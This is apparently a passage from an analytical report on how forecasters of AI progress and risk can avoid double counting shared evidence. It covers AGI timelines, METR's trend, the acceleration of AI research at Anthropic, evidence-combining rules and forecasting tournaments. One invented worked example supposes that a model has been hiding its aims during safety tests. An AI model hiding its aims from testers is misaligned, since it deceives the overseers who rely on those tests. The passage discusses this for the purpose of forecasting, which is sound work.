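| Biological Anchors, a model based on computing power | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (with newer data) |

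The definitions differ too, since the survey question was about machines that outperform people at every task, while Metaculus uses an easier standard. Elsewhere, Sarma and colleagues go further, writing that the range of estimates has narrowed and that central estimates from several methods cluster in the 2030s, though the survey's estimate of 2047 falls outside that cluster.

The methods have different weaknesses, which is the best reason to give their agreement some weight. Survey answers depend heavily on wording: in the 2023 survey, researchers put the full automation of labour in 2116, 69 years after the date they gave for machines that outperform people at every task. Prediction markets work poorly for questions that will not resolve for decades. Biological Anchors relies on estimates of the human brain's computing power that vary by orders of magnitude. None of these weaknesses easily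 explains why answers to an unchanged question would move to earlier dates, and it would be a coincidence if three unrelated errors had all shifted the forecasts in the same direction.

But the errors may be related. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts on public platforms often move quickly after a major AI release. Surveys will reflect the same releases, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. People who build compute-based models update them with data on those systems, and Metaculus forecasters can read both the surveys and the models. Forecasts from all three methods will shift whether or not the releases are a good guide to how close AGI is. So their agreement is good evidence that informed people were impressed by the same events, but weaker evidence that they were right to be impressed.

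Sarma and colleagues recognise much of this. They warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors, and they want new models with different assumptions to test whether the apparent convergence reflects "genuine signal or shared blind spots". Yet they rate the shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal, in a table whose ratings are supposed to account for independence. If it is still unclear whether the forecasters share blind spots, that rating is too high.

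They also cite what they call an independent European assessment of the same evidence. That assessment, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), concludes from trends in AI capabilities and expert judgment that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. RAND (2025) first published it through its own European arm. A second team may well have checked the reasoning, but it did not add separate evidence.

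The RAND review has ties to its subject. Its authors thank Ajeya Cotra, who built Biological Anchors, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of a well-known AGI scenario, for their comments. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the prose under human direction. The authors checked every citation and saw no consistent bias in the models' errors, though they watched for blind spots that the models might share. Expert comments usually improve a review, and these ties don't show that its conclusions are wrong, but they make it harder to treat the review as independent confirmation of the commenters' work.

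### AI 2027 and METR's graph

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes how AI systems might automate AI research within a few years and then far surpass human abilities. It appeared on 3 April 2025, sixteen days after METR's paper on time horizons. Some readers treat the two as separate evidence that AGI is near. Others object that the scenario's dates depend on METR's trend, which would make the scenario and the paper a single piece of evidence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors reply that they held their views before METR published its graph.

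Some of those earlier views are recorded in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Kokotajlo published in 2021. A forum post by Manuel, also titled *AI 2027*, quotes him on those predictions. The *AI 2027* scenario itself lists extrapolated trends, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI among its sources.

The reply is a reason to think the scenario adds something to the graph, but not to treat the two as independent findings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will do most programming by 2030. METR's trend has a likelihood ratio of 3, and any earlier evidence behind *AI 2027* has an independent ratio of 2. If *AI 2027* simply took its forecast from METR's graph, it adds nothing to the graph, and the probability is 43%. If it also had earlier evidence behind it, the combined ratio is 6 and the probability is 60%. But by April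 2025 the forecast could have taken METR's trend into account as well, in which case its own ratio is already 6. A reader who then multiplies by METR's 3 counts the trend twice, and gets a ratio of 18 and a probability of 82%.

Even views that predate METR's 2025 graph may rest partly on the same models that it plots. The graph's trend starts with models from 2019, and anyone who wrote about the future of AI in 2021 had already seen some of them. METR did measure those models in a new way, which is useful.

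The argument from timing is weaker for the group's later forecasts. The AI Futures Project's current model takes METR's time horizon as an input, so its new forecasts are no longer separate from METR's trend, though they don't follow from that trend alone. According to the METR post, one setting, which controls how quickly successive doublings speed up, can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on what its value should be. The date therefore depends heavily on the modeler's choice of value. A forecaster can better judge what the group adds to METR's measurements by asking for the reasons behind that choice.

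The same caution applies to citations. Sarma and colleagues include a projection that AI agents might complete week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027, and cite both METR's paper and the timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* for it. They may only have meant to credit both, but a reader who tallies references will count the same trend twice.

### Combining experts who read the same evidence

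Once forecasters have found an overlap, they need a way to combine the estimates that accounts for it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers one set of options. Lohn argues that a single probability of catastrophe hides how much an expert doesn't know. He instead divides each expert's view into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. He calls the first part "belief" in a catastrophe, and the sum of the first part and ignorance "plausibility".

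In one of his examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe and confident of the opposite for the rest. An analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, so the analyst multiplies both figures by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance. Lohn then combines the two views by three different rules:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.045 | 0.255 | 0.7 |
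| Expert B | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| Both, by Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.419 | 0.503 |
| Both, by Yager's rule | 0.076 | 0.408 | 0.516 |
| Both, by logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.248 | 0.7 |

Lohn states that Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both assume the experts are independent. Yager's rule adds conflict between experts to the ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and scales up what is left. Both rules raise belief in a catastrophe above what either expert held alone and reduce ignorance by more than a quarter. This makes sense if the second expert brings new evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is close to averaging and here leaves the ignorance at 0.7.

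The choice of rule matters more as the number of experts grows. If ten people hold Expert A's view because they all read the same paper, Dempster's rule reduces the ignorance from 0.7 to about 0.04, so the analyst appears to know almost everything. Logarithmic pooling returns Expert A's original figures no matter how many people repeat them.

For ordinary probabilities, logarithmic pooling also counts new shared evidence only once. Suppose several forecasters see the same new test result and each multiplies their odds by 3. If an analyst pools their estimates with weights that add up to 1, the pooled odds also rise by a factor of 3. The analyst would get the same odds by pooling the forecasters' earlier estimates and then updating on the test result.

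Lohn accounts for dependence by giving separate rules for independent experts and for experts who assess the same evidence. But the analyst has to know which case applies, and most people who forecast AI risk are somewhere in between. One compromise is to group forecasters by the source of their evidence first. An analyst could pool everyone who relies on METR's trend into a single view, then use Dempster's rule to combine it with the view of an expert who relies on different evidence, though finding such an expert may be the harder part.

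## What happens when these methods are applied to AI evidence?

When forecasters group AI evidence by origin, the leading answer may stay the same while the confidence they can justify falls sharply. This happens when they estimate how much AI is now speeding up AI development, because most of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. One observation may also bear on two questions, and forecasters who use a separate matrix for each question lose the connection between the answers.

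The works on AI risk discussed here use surveys, trend lines, scenarios and causal diagrams. None uses an ACH matrix, though analysts may have tried one in unpublished work. In the examples below, the reported measurements are real, but the marks, likelihoods and starting probabilities are invented.

### Three answers to one question

AI can speed up AI development by writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much faster AI models now improve than they would without this help. There are three hypotheses:

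- **H1:** AI at least doubles the pace, and the effect lasts.
- **H2:** AI raises the pace by more than 10% but less than double.
- **H3:** AI raises the pace by 10% or less.

The pace of improvement is different from individual staff productivity. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the project takes 55% of the original time and the pace rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the pace would only double. Anthropic cites this limit, known as Amdahl's law, and says human code review has already become a bottleneck for the company.

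### The evidence on AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is a large change in who writes the code, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speed-up for engineers. The share also depends on what people count, such as whether they include scripts that are run only once.

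A newer measure covers research as well as code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, devised the scale, on which "leads" means that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

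Reports of even this one announcement differ. Mint reports that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that it led 26% and also collaborated on about 90%. Both describe the same blog post, though a reader might take them for separate findings and try to reconcile them.

Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up.

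Staff estimates of how much AI increases their output have also risen. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that by October, people using the company's most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 times. METR considered the later estimates very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls and individual gains don't translate directly into gains for a company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

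Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes on each model's abilities and risks, also include direct estimates of the pace of improvement. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. The Haiku figure is less than a doubling, but the Opus figure is a lower bound, so it doesn't rule one out.

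The newest figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. The assessment used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

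This increase, which headlines described as a doubling, includes acceleration from every cause. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it, and guesses that about 80% of it is due to AI. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 0.72, so AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. That falls under H2, although METR's uncertainty extends well into H1.

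The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Forecasters should therefore be careful about extending Anthropic's result to the whole industry.

Epoch's public index gives less support for a recent acceleration. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch thinks a faster trend began in early 2024. That was before Claude wrote more than a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so AI assistance is unlikely to have started the trend. Even thezvi, who believes progress is accelerating, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a steady rate with one jump, at Mythos Preview.

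The last item concerns OpenAI's data on how often its models complete internal research tasks, which Naam examines in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Their success rate was 80% at a task length of roughly 15 minutes. Naam compares that length with an estimate of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's coding tasks, 16 times as long, though he acknowledges that the tasks differ.

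Naam's figures are good evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone. They are weaker evidence about how much AI helps researchers, since an assistant that needs frequent correction can still save a lot of time. According to Infobae, Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as this kind of assistant.

Naam also argues that the feedback loop, in which AI builds better AI, would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a related conclusion with an economic model in which new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. These arguments matter for forecasts of runaway progress, but they do little to distinguish between the three hypotheses here, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the current pace.

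### Scoring the rows, then the groups

An analyst who marks each remaining item on a first reading might produce this matrix, where C means consistent and I means inconsistent:

| Evidence | H1: doubling or more | H2: smaller effect | H3: negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1. Claude writes over 80% of merged code | C | C | I |
| E2. Claude leads 26% of research and development | C | C | I |
| E3. Claude speeds up training code 52-fold | C | C | I |
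| E4. Staff report producing 4 to 12 times as much | C | C | I |
| E5. Haiku 5.5 card estimates 1.7 times the earlier pace | I | C | I |
| E6. METR estimates 1.9 times the earlier pace | C | C | I |
| E7. Public benchmark trend shows little new acceleration | I | C | C |
| E8. OpenAI's models work alone for only about 15 minutes | I | C | C |
| **Inconsistency score** | **3** | **0** | **6** |

The smaller effect does best by a clear margin, and a negligible effect looks twice as bad as a doubling. But the first six rows all rest on Anthropic's data. This difficulty is common because, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, useful evidence on the subject is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

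METR's assessment is the hardest to classify as independent or not. METR chose its own methods and tested whether computing power could explain the result. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so the finding probably doesn't just reflect the team's expectations. But the benchmark scores and the index came from Anthropic. The company also redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment of it.

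METR is therefore like a second expert examining the same photograph, who may correct the first interpretation but cannot tell us about anything outside the picture. METR's 1.9 and the Haiku card's 1.7 are successive readings of the same index, so the analyst should use only the newer figure.

Agreement from people who know the same data adds little evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement helps confirm that METR did not misunderstand the company's records. The many news articles about METR's assessment add no evidence of acceleration.

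If the analyst groups the rows by the origin of the data, the matrix becomes much shorter:

| Origin | H1: doubling or more | H2: smaller effect | H3: negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data, using METR's estimate | C | C | I |
| Public benchmark scores | I | C | C |
| OpenAI's research tasks | I | C | C |
| **Inconsistency score** | **2** | **0** | **1** |

H2 still leads, but the other two hypotheses have swapped places. The swap is misleading because the inconsistency score gives every item the same weight, as it did in the fuel tank matrix. The evidence against a negligible effect is a direct estimate of the pace of improvement, while the two items against a doubling are indirect. If the analyst gave METR its own row, H1 and H3 would tie at 2.

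The analyst can correct for this by estimating how likely each group of evidence would be under each hypothesis. With equal starting probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Origin | H1: doubling or more | H2: smaller effect | H3: negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data, using METR's estimate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Public benchmark scores | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI's research tasks | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
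| Product | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.028 |
| **Revised probability** | **22%** | **67%** | **10%** |

Suppose the analyst also counts Anthropic's other five items as independent evidence, and judges each one twice as likely under H1 or H2 as under H3. Together they reduce the weight of H3 by a factor of 32, and its probability falls from 10% to 0.4%. H2 is the most likely hypothesis in both calculations, but the double counting makes H3 look so unlikely that a forecaster might ignore it.

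The other five items probably deserve some extra weight. For instance, the data on code and research confirm that staff use AI for much of their work, which a benchmark score cannot show. But evidence that didn't originate with Anthropic would help more than a seventh number from the company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures that other companies could also report, such as the share of their research spending that goes to capital.

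### When a company reports against its own interest

Grouping evidence by company can hide disagreement within the group. Anthropic publishes impressive figures, but it also describes an eightfold rise in code per engineer as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. It also thinks its March 2026 staff survey overstated the benefit of AI. If a company wants to appear fast, statements like these are more informative than claims that make it look fast.

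Suppose a company whose AI greatly speeds up its research reports a high figure for the speedup 90% of the time and a low one 10% of the time. A company whose AI has little effect is tempted to exaggerate, so it reports a high figure half the time and a low one the other half. A high figure then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 in favour of a large effect, while a low figure has a ratio of 5 in favour of a small one.

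It is hard to know which answer suits Anthropic, but two of its interests would favour a high figure. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat, and investors may like evidence of rapid progress. Its chief executive has also called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration strengthens his case.

A low figure may be more convenient in safety documents. Anthropic has thresholds for the risks of automated research, and a lower estimate makes it easier to argue that its models are below them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

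The estimate of 1.7 appeared in a system card, which is partly a safety document, so the analyst shouldn't treat it as an admission against interest, even though a doubling would have been better advertising. This isn't evidence that Anthropic adjusted the number, but the analyst should consider who would read each report before deciding what to infer from its publication.

### One observation across two questions

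The questions so far have concerned the present pace of AI development. Forecasts of catastrophe combine several questions, and the answers may depend on one another. Suppose a forecaster is interested in two of them:

- **A:** AI capabilities advance fast over the next few years.
- **B:** Present alignment methods, which developers use to make AI systems behave as intended, fail on stronger systems.

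The forecaster starts with probabilities of 50% for A and 40% for B, and treats them as independent. A developer then discovers that its new model, much stronger than the last, has been hiding its aims during safety tests. The forecaster thinks the probability of this observation is 80% if A and B are both true, and 20% otherwise.

To update both answers together, the forecaster considers four joint hypotheses, each of which combines an answer to A with an answer to B:

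| Joint hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of the observation | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 50% |
| A but not B | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 18.75% |
| B but not A | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 12.5% |
| Neither | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 18.75% |

The products add up to 0.32, and dividing each by this total gives the revised probabilities. Adding the rows in which A is true gives 69% for A, and the same method gives 62.5% for B. The probability that both are true is 50%, but multiplying 69% by 62.5% would give only 43%.

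At this stage, separate matrices would give the right answer to each question. For A alone, the observation has a likelihood ratio of 2.2, which raises the probability from 50% to 69%. For B alone, the ratio is 2.5, which raises it from 40% to 62.5%. But neither matrix records that the observation has made the two answers dependent.

The forecaster will need that information when more evidence arrives. The probability that alignment methods fail should rise from 62.5% to 73% if capabilities turn out to be advancing fast, and fall back to 40% if they don't. A forecaster who kept two separate matrices would leave it at 62.5% in both cases.

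After a second observation, the separate matrices also give the wrong probabilities for A and B individually. Suppose another developer independently finds the same behaviour, with the same probabilities as before. Updating the joint hypotheses gives 87.5% for A, 85% for B and 80% for both. Applying the original likelihood ratios again in two separate matrices gives 83% for A and 81% for B, and multiplying these gives 67% for both.

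The separate matrices fail because they treat the two observations as conditionally independent when they are not. If we know whether A and B are each true, the first observation doesn't change the probability of the second. But if we know only that A is true, the first observation makes B more likely, which makes the second observation more likely. The evidence is therefore correlated even though neither developer copied the other.

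An analyst could solve the problem by giving an ACH matrix a column for each joint hypothesis. Two yes-or-no questions require four columns, but three require eight, which is more than the seven that Heuer considered manageable.

### Modelling many linked questions

People who study AI risk have encountered this problem in scenario planning, which tests a policy against several possible futures. An overview by Convergence Analysis, a research group, describes three ways to handle many linked uncertainties.

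Hua and Belfield examined how well European competition law would work under different conditions, such as the speed of AI development and the number of leading developers. Their conditions allowed 486 combinations, so they mostly considered each condition separately. But the effect of one condition can depend on the others. For example, someone might prefer AI to develop slowly if alignment is hard, and quickly if it is easy.

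Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each of 14 uncertainties, which could combine in more than 15 million ways. They then used a computer to find combinations that fitted the experts' forecasts, and arrived at four scenarios. This approach accounts for links between uncertainties, but any mistakes the experts share will also affect the scenarios.

The third approach is the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, by Clarke and colleagues. They drew a diagram of 26 factors that affect the probability of an existential catastrophe, either directly or through one another. Each factor has a more detailed model. Someone assessing a policy can change the factor it affects and follow the consequences through the diagram.

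A Bayesian network adds probabilities to a diagram of this kind. If 26 factors each had two possible values, there would be about 67 million joint hypotheses, too many for anyone to assess. But if each factor depended directly on no more than three others, the network would need at most 208 probabilities, and a computer could calculate the rest from those.

An analyst can also turn a written argument into a network by rewriting each claim as a question with distinct answers. Filling in the probability tables often exposes gaps. For example, an author may explain why alignment could fail without saying how much the chance of failure depends on the speed of progress.

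In the example of A and B, both questions would have an arrow to the observation. Suppose the analyst enters the observation and then learns that AI is speeding up AI research. This is evidence for A, and on its own it would have raised the probability of A from 50% to 70%. In the network, it raises A from 69% to 84%. It also raises B from 62.5% to 67%. The new evidence is not directly about alignment, but fast progress makes "both" a better explanation of the model's behaviour.

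Convergence Analysis considers the approach of Clarke and colleagues relatively fragile because much of the work has to be right from the start. A simple diagram is unlikely to capture a complex and unprecedented process. For similar reasons, safety engineers have moved away from simple models of cause and effect. A forecaster can still use a network to work out what a set of beliefs implies, but a wrong arrow may distort many of the answers.

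### Do the invented likelihoods do all the work?

A sceptic would be partly right to object that these calculations only return numbers that someone made up. Forecasters can test how far the objection applies by changing the numbers.

In the matrix on acceleration, the case against a negligible effect (H3) is fairly robust. The analyst gave METR's finding a probability of 0.05 if the effect is negligible. Raising this to 0.2 increases the probability of H3 from 10% to 32%, but a smaller but material effect (H2) is still more probable, at 51%. H3 becomes more probable than H2 only if the analyst thinks METR's finding would be nearly two-thirds as likely under H3 as under H2. A sceptic who starts with 60% for H3, 30% for H2 and 10% for H1 still ends with only 22% for H3.

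The choice between H1 and H2 is much less secure. It depends on the public benchmarks and OpenAI's research tasks. Public scores omit unreleased models, and OpenAI's tasks test whether AI succeeds without human help, which is a poor measure of its value as an assistant. If the analyst drops both items, H1 and H2 tie at 48%. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI is speeding up development at Anthropic more strongly than it supports any claim about whether AI has doubled the speed.

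The exact probabilities in the two-question example depend heavily on the invented figures. If the observation is twice as likely when A and B are both true, instead of four times, the probability of both is 33%. If it is ten times as likely, the probability is 71%. But multiplying the separate answers underestimates this probability by 4 points in the first case and 7 in the second. With these starting probabilities, the error never exceeds 7.5 points.

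A different assumption matters more. The original figures imply that the observation becomes likely only if A and B are both true. The forecaster could instead think that each one contributes separately, or that either is enough:

| What makes the observation likely | A | B | Both | A multiplied by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both needed | 69% | 62.5% | 50% | 43% |
| Each doubles its probability | 67% | 57% | 38% | 38% |
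| Either is enough | 65% | 52% | 26% | 33% |

In the second row, the observation has a probability of 0.8 if A and B are both true, 0.4 if only one is, and 0.2 if neither is. The answers remain independent, so using separate matrices loses no information. In the third row, the probability is 0.8 if at least one is true and 0.2 otherwise. Multiplying the separate answers overestimates the probability that both are true, because either one alone can explain the observation.

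The forecaster's main task is therefore to decide what could have caused the observation. A model might hide its aims because it is capable enough to do so and its training failed to prevent it. That explanation would require both conditions, but a badly designed safety test could make a model appear to hide its aims whatever the answers to A and B. A forecaster who finds the second explanation plausible should raise the probability of the observation under the other three joint hypotheses, which weakens the link between the two questions.

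## How do forecasting tournaments handle shared information?

Tournament organisers deal with shared information mainly when they combine forecasts, not when forecasters gather evidence. The Good Judgment Project, the best-known team of tournament forecasters, taught its members to reason about probabilities but not to trace reports to their origins. It then adjusted the combined forecast partly according to how diverse the forecasters were. Tournaments usually score each question separately, so forecasters get no direct credit for knowing how the answers are linked.

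### What the Good Judgment Project taught

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA sponsored four forecasting tournaments on questions of interest to US intelligence agencies, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, one of five university-based teams, won. Over two years, 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events (Tetlock 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit the win to training, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and prediction markets, elite teams of superforecasters, and carefully tuned ways of combining forecasts.

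The training took less than an hour a year. At first, some forecasters learned probabilistic reasoning, including how to use base rates, which are the frequencies of similar events in the past. Others learned to build scenarios by identifying causes, questioning assumptions and imagining the best and worst cases. The project later merged the two courses and added lessons on politics. It had modelled the scenario course on training that intelligence analysts already received, and several other lessons also resemble parts of structured analytic techniques:

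| Lesson | Closest part of a structured technique |
|---|---|
| Start from the base rate | None in ACH, which has no place for starting probabilities |
| Question assumptions | ACH's list of evidence, which includes assumptions |
| Break the question into causes | Argument maps, which divide a conclusion into smaller claims |
| Update when news arrives | ACH's list of signs that would change the analyst's mind |
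| Consider other perspectives | ACH's first step, in which a varied group suggests hypotheses |

The ten principles in the final course don't include checking whether sources are independent. Forecasters learned the value of averaging independent evidence and how to change a forecast by as much as new evidence warrants. But someone who read three articles based on one leaked memo could follow both lessons and still update three times on the same information.

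More recent practice looks similar. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko and Chris Adams, who did well in a RAND tournament, say they start from historical data, look for what might change the trend and revise their forecasts regularly. Neither mentions tracing news to its source, though Adams distrusts forecasts based on news reports because such reports invite gut reactions.

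Matveyenko also recommends breaking questions into parts, but this can hide dependence between the parts. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, each 50% likely when considered alone. (This example is invented, as are the others in this section without a named source.) If the steps are independent, the disaster has a 12.5% chance. If one cause would bring about all three, the chance is 50%. The forecaster therefore has to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened.

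### Did the training work?

The tournament measured accuracy by the Brier score, which *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* defines as the sum of squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. The project carried each forecast forward until the forecaster changed it and averaged the score over all the days, so an outdated forecast kept worsening the forecaster's score.

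Each year the project compared forecasters whom it had randomly assigned to training with others who had none:

| Year | Average score without training | Average score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% (probability course), 11% (scenario course) |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year. The scenario course did as well as the probability course, which supports analysts' traditional training more than the ACH trials did. But the scenario course also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, which improves accuracy by itself.

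*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* disputes the original interpretation. It reanalyses the tournament data with a model of each forecaster's underlying ability and argues that uncontrolled differences in method affected the conclusions about training and teams. Timing may be one such difference, because forecasting gets easier as a deadline approaches. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.3 forecasts per question and untrained ones made 1.9, so some of the improvement may have come from checking the news more often.

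### When forecasters read one another

According to Tetlock, teams that shared information and discussed their reasons were more accurate. Sharing spreads useful facts, but it also makes members' forecasts less independent.

In the project's final year, an experiment had forecasters read and rate one another's explanations. In the researchers' example, Forecaster A gives a 15% chance of a no-fly zone over Syria and explains why. Forecaster B reads the explanation, lowers her own forecast from 30% to 15%, and notes that A's explanation was the reason. Someone who saw only the two forecasts might take them for separate judgments, but B's note records their source lineage. The project used such notes to measure how persuasive people were, but an organiser could also use them to find forecasts that rest on the same argument.

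A forecaster can protect some independence by making a forecast before reading anyone else's. Adams says he did this in RAND's tournament. The Delphi method requires it, and organisers who keep the first-round answers have a record of what people thought before they influenced one another. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reviews forecasting research and concludes that Delphi improves accuracy, but only about as much as other ways of organising a group. Collecting first answers separately also doesn't make them independent if everyone has read the same article beforehand.

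### How many forecasters does a crowd really contain?

If *n* forecasters make independent errors of similar size, the variance of their average is 1/*n* of one person's variance. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the effective number of forecasters, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), the formula that section one applied to reports. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) traces it to a measure that Leslie Kish devised for surveys in 1965. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8:

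| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

However large the crowd, it is equivalent to at most 1/*ρ* independent forecasters, where *ρ* is the correlation between forecasters' errors. The formula assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low. If forecasters share a bias, averaging their forecasts doesn't remove it.

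*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the combined US forecast for COVID-19 had 66% of the error of a simple baseline, while the best single model had 67%. Many of the contributing models made similar mistakes. One cluster of 14 had an average correlation of 0.86, which by the formula makes them equivalent to little more than one independent model.

A forecaster with different information can add more than many similar ones. Suppose four equally accurate forecasters have errors that correlate at 0.8. Together they are only as informative as about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding a fifth forecaster of the same kind barely raises that number. Adding one whose errors are unrelated to the others' instead raises it to 1.7 in a simple average, or to 2.2 if the organiser gives that person more weight than each of the others.

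### Extremizing the average

The average forecast can be too cautious even when every forecaster has reasoned well. Organisers can correct this by extremizing, which means moving the average *p* away from 50%:

**extremized forecast = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)**

The formula raises the odds to the power of *a*. When *a* is 1, the forecast stays the same. When *a* is 2, an average of 0.70 (odds of 7 to 3) becomes about 0.84 (49 to 9).

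Extremizing can be right when forecasters hold different evidence. If two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a different, independent item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, each will say 70%. Someone who had both items would multiply the ratios and arrive at 84%. But if both forecasters found the same item, the correct answer is still 70%, and extremizing counts the item twice. On average, the Brier score penalises an organiser who says 84% when the evidence supports 70% as much as one who says 70% when it supports 84%.

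In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing an average forecast, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Random errors pull the average towards the middle, because someone who ought to say 95% can be at most 5 points too high but may be far too low. Forecasters also know that they lack some relevant information, so they sensibly make less extreme forecasts, but the crowd as a whole knows more than any of them. The second reason weakens as their information overlaps more. Ville Satopää and colleagues built a mathematical model of this overlap, in which the right amount of extremizing depends on how information is divided among the forecasters. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that extremizing simulates the effect of sharing information, so there is nothing to simulate if everyone already has the same information.

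The Good Judgment Project extremized its combined forecasts by different amounts depending on how diverse and sophisticated the forecasters were, according to the research group AI Impacts. The group says the practice is still controversial. It also reports that individual superforecasters did almost as well as the project's combined forecast, so choosing good forecasters may have mattered more than the formula.

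Organisers can tune the exponent *a* on questions whose answers are known, but the best value for one subject may be wrong for another. If ten forecasters say 70% after reading METR's chart of time horizons, an exponent of 2 raises the combined forecast to 84%, even though all ten read the same chart. Organisers have few chances to discover this mistake on long-range AI questions, because most won't have answers for years.

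### Why separate scores ignore links between questions

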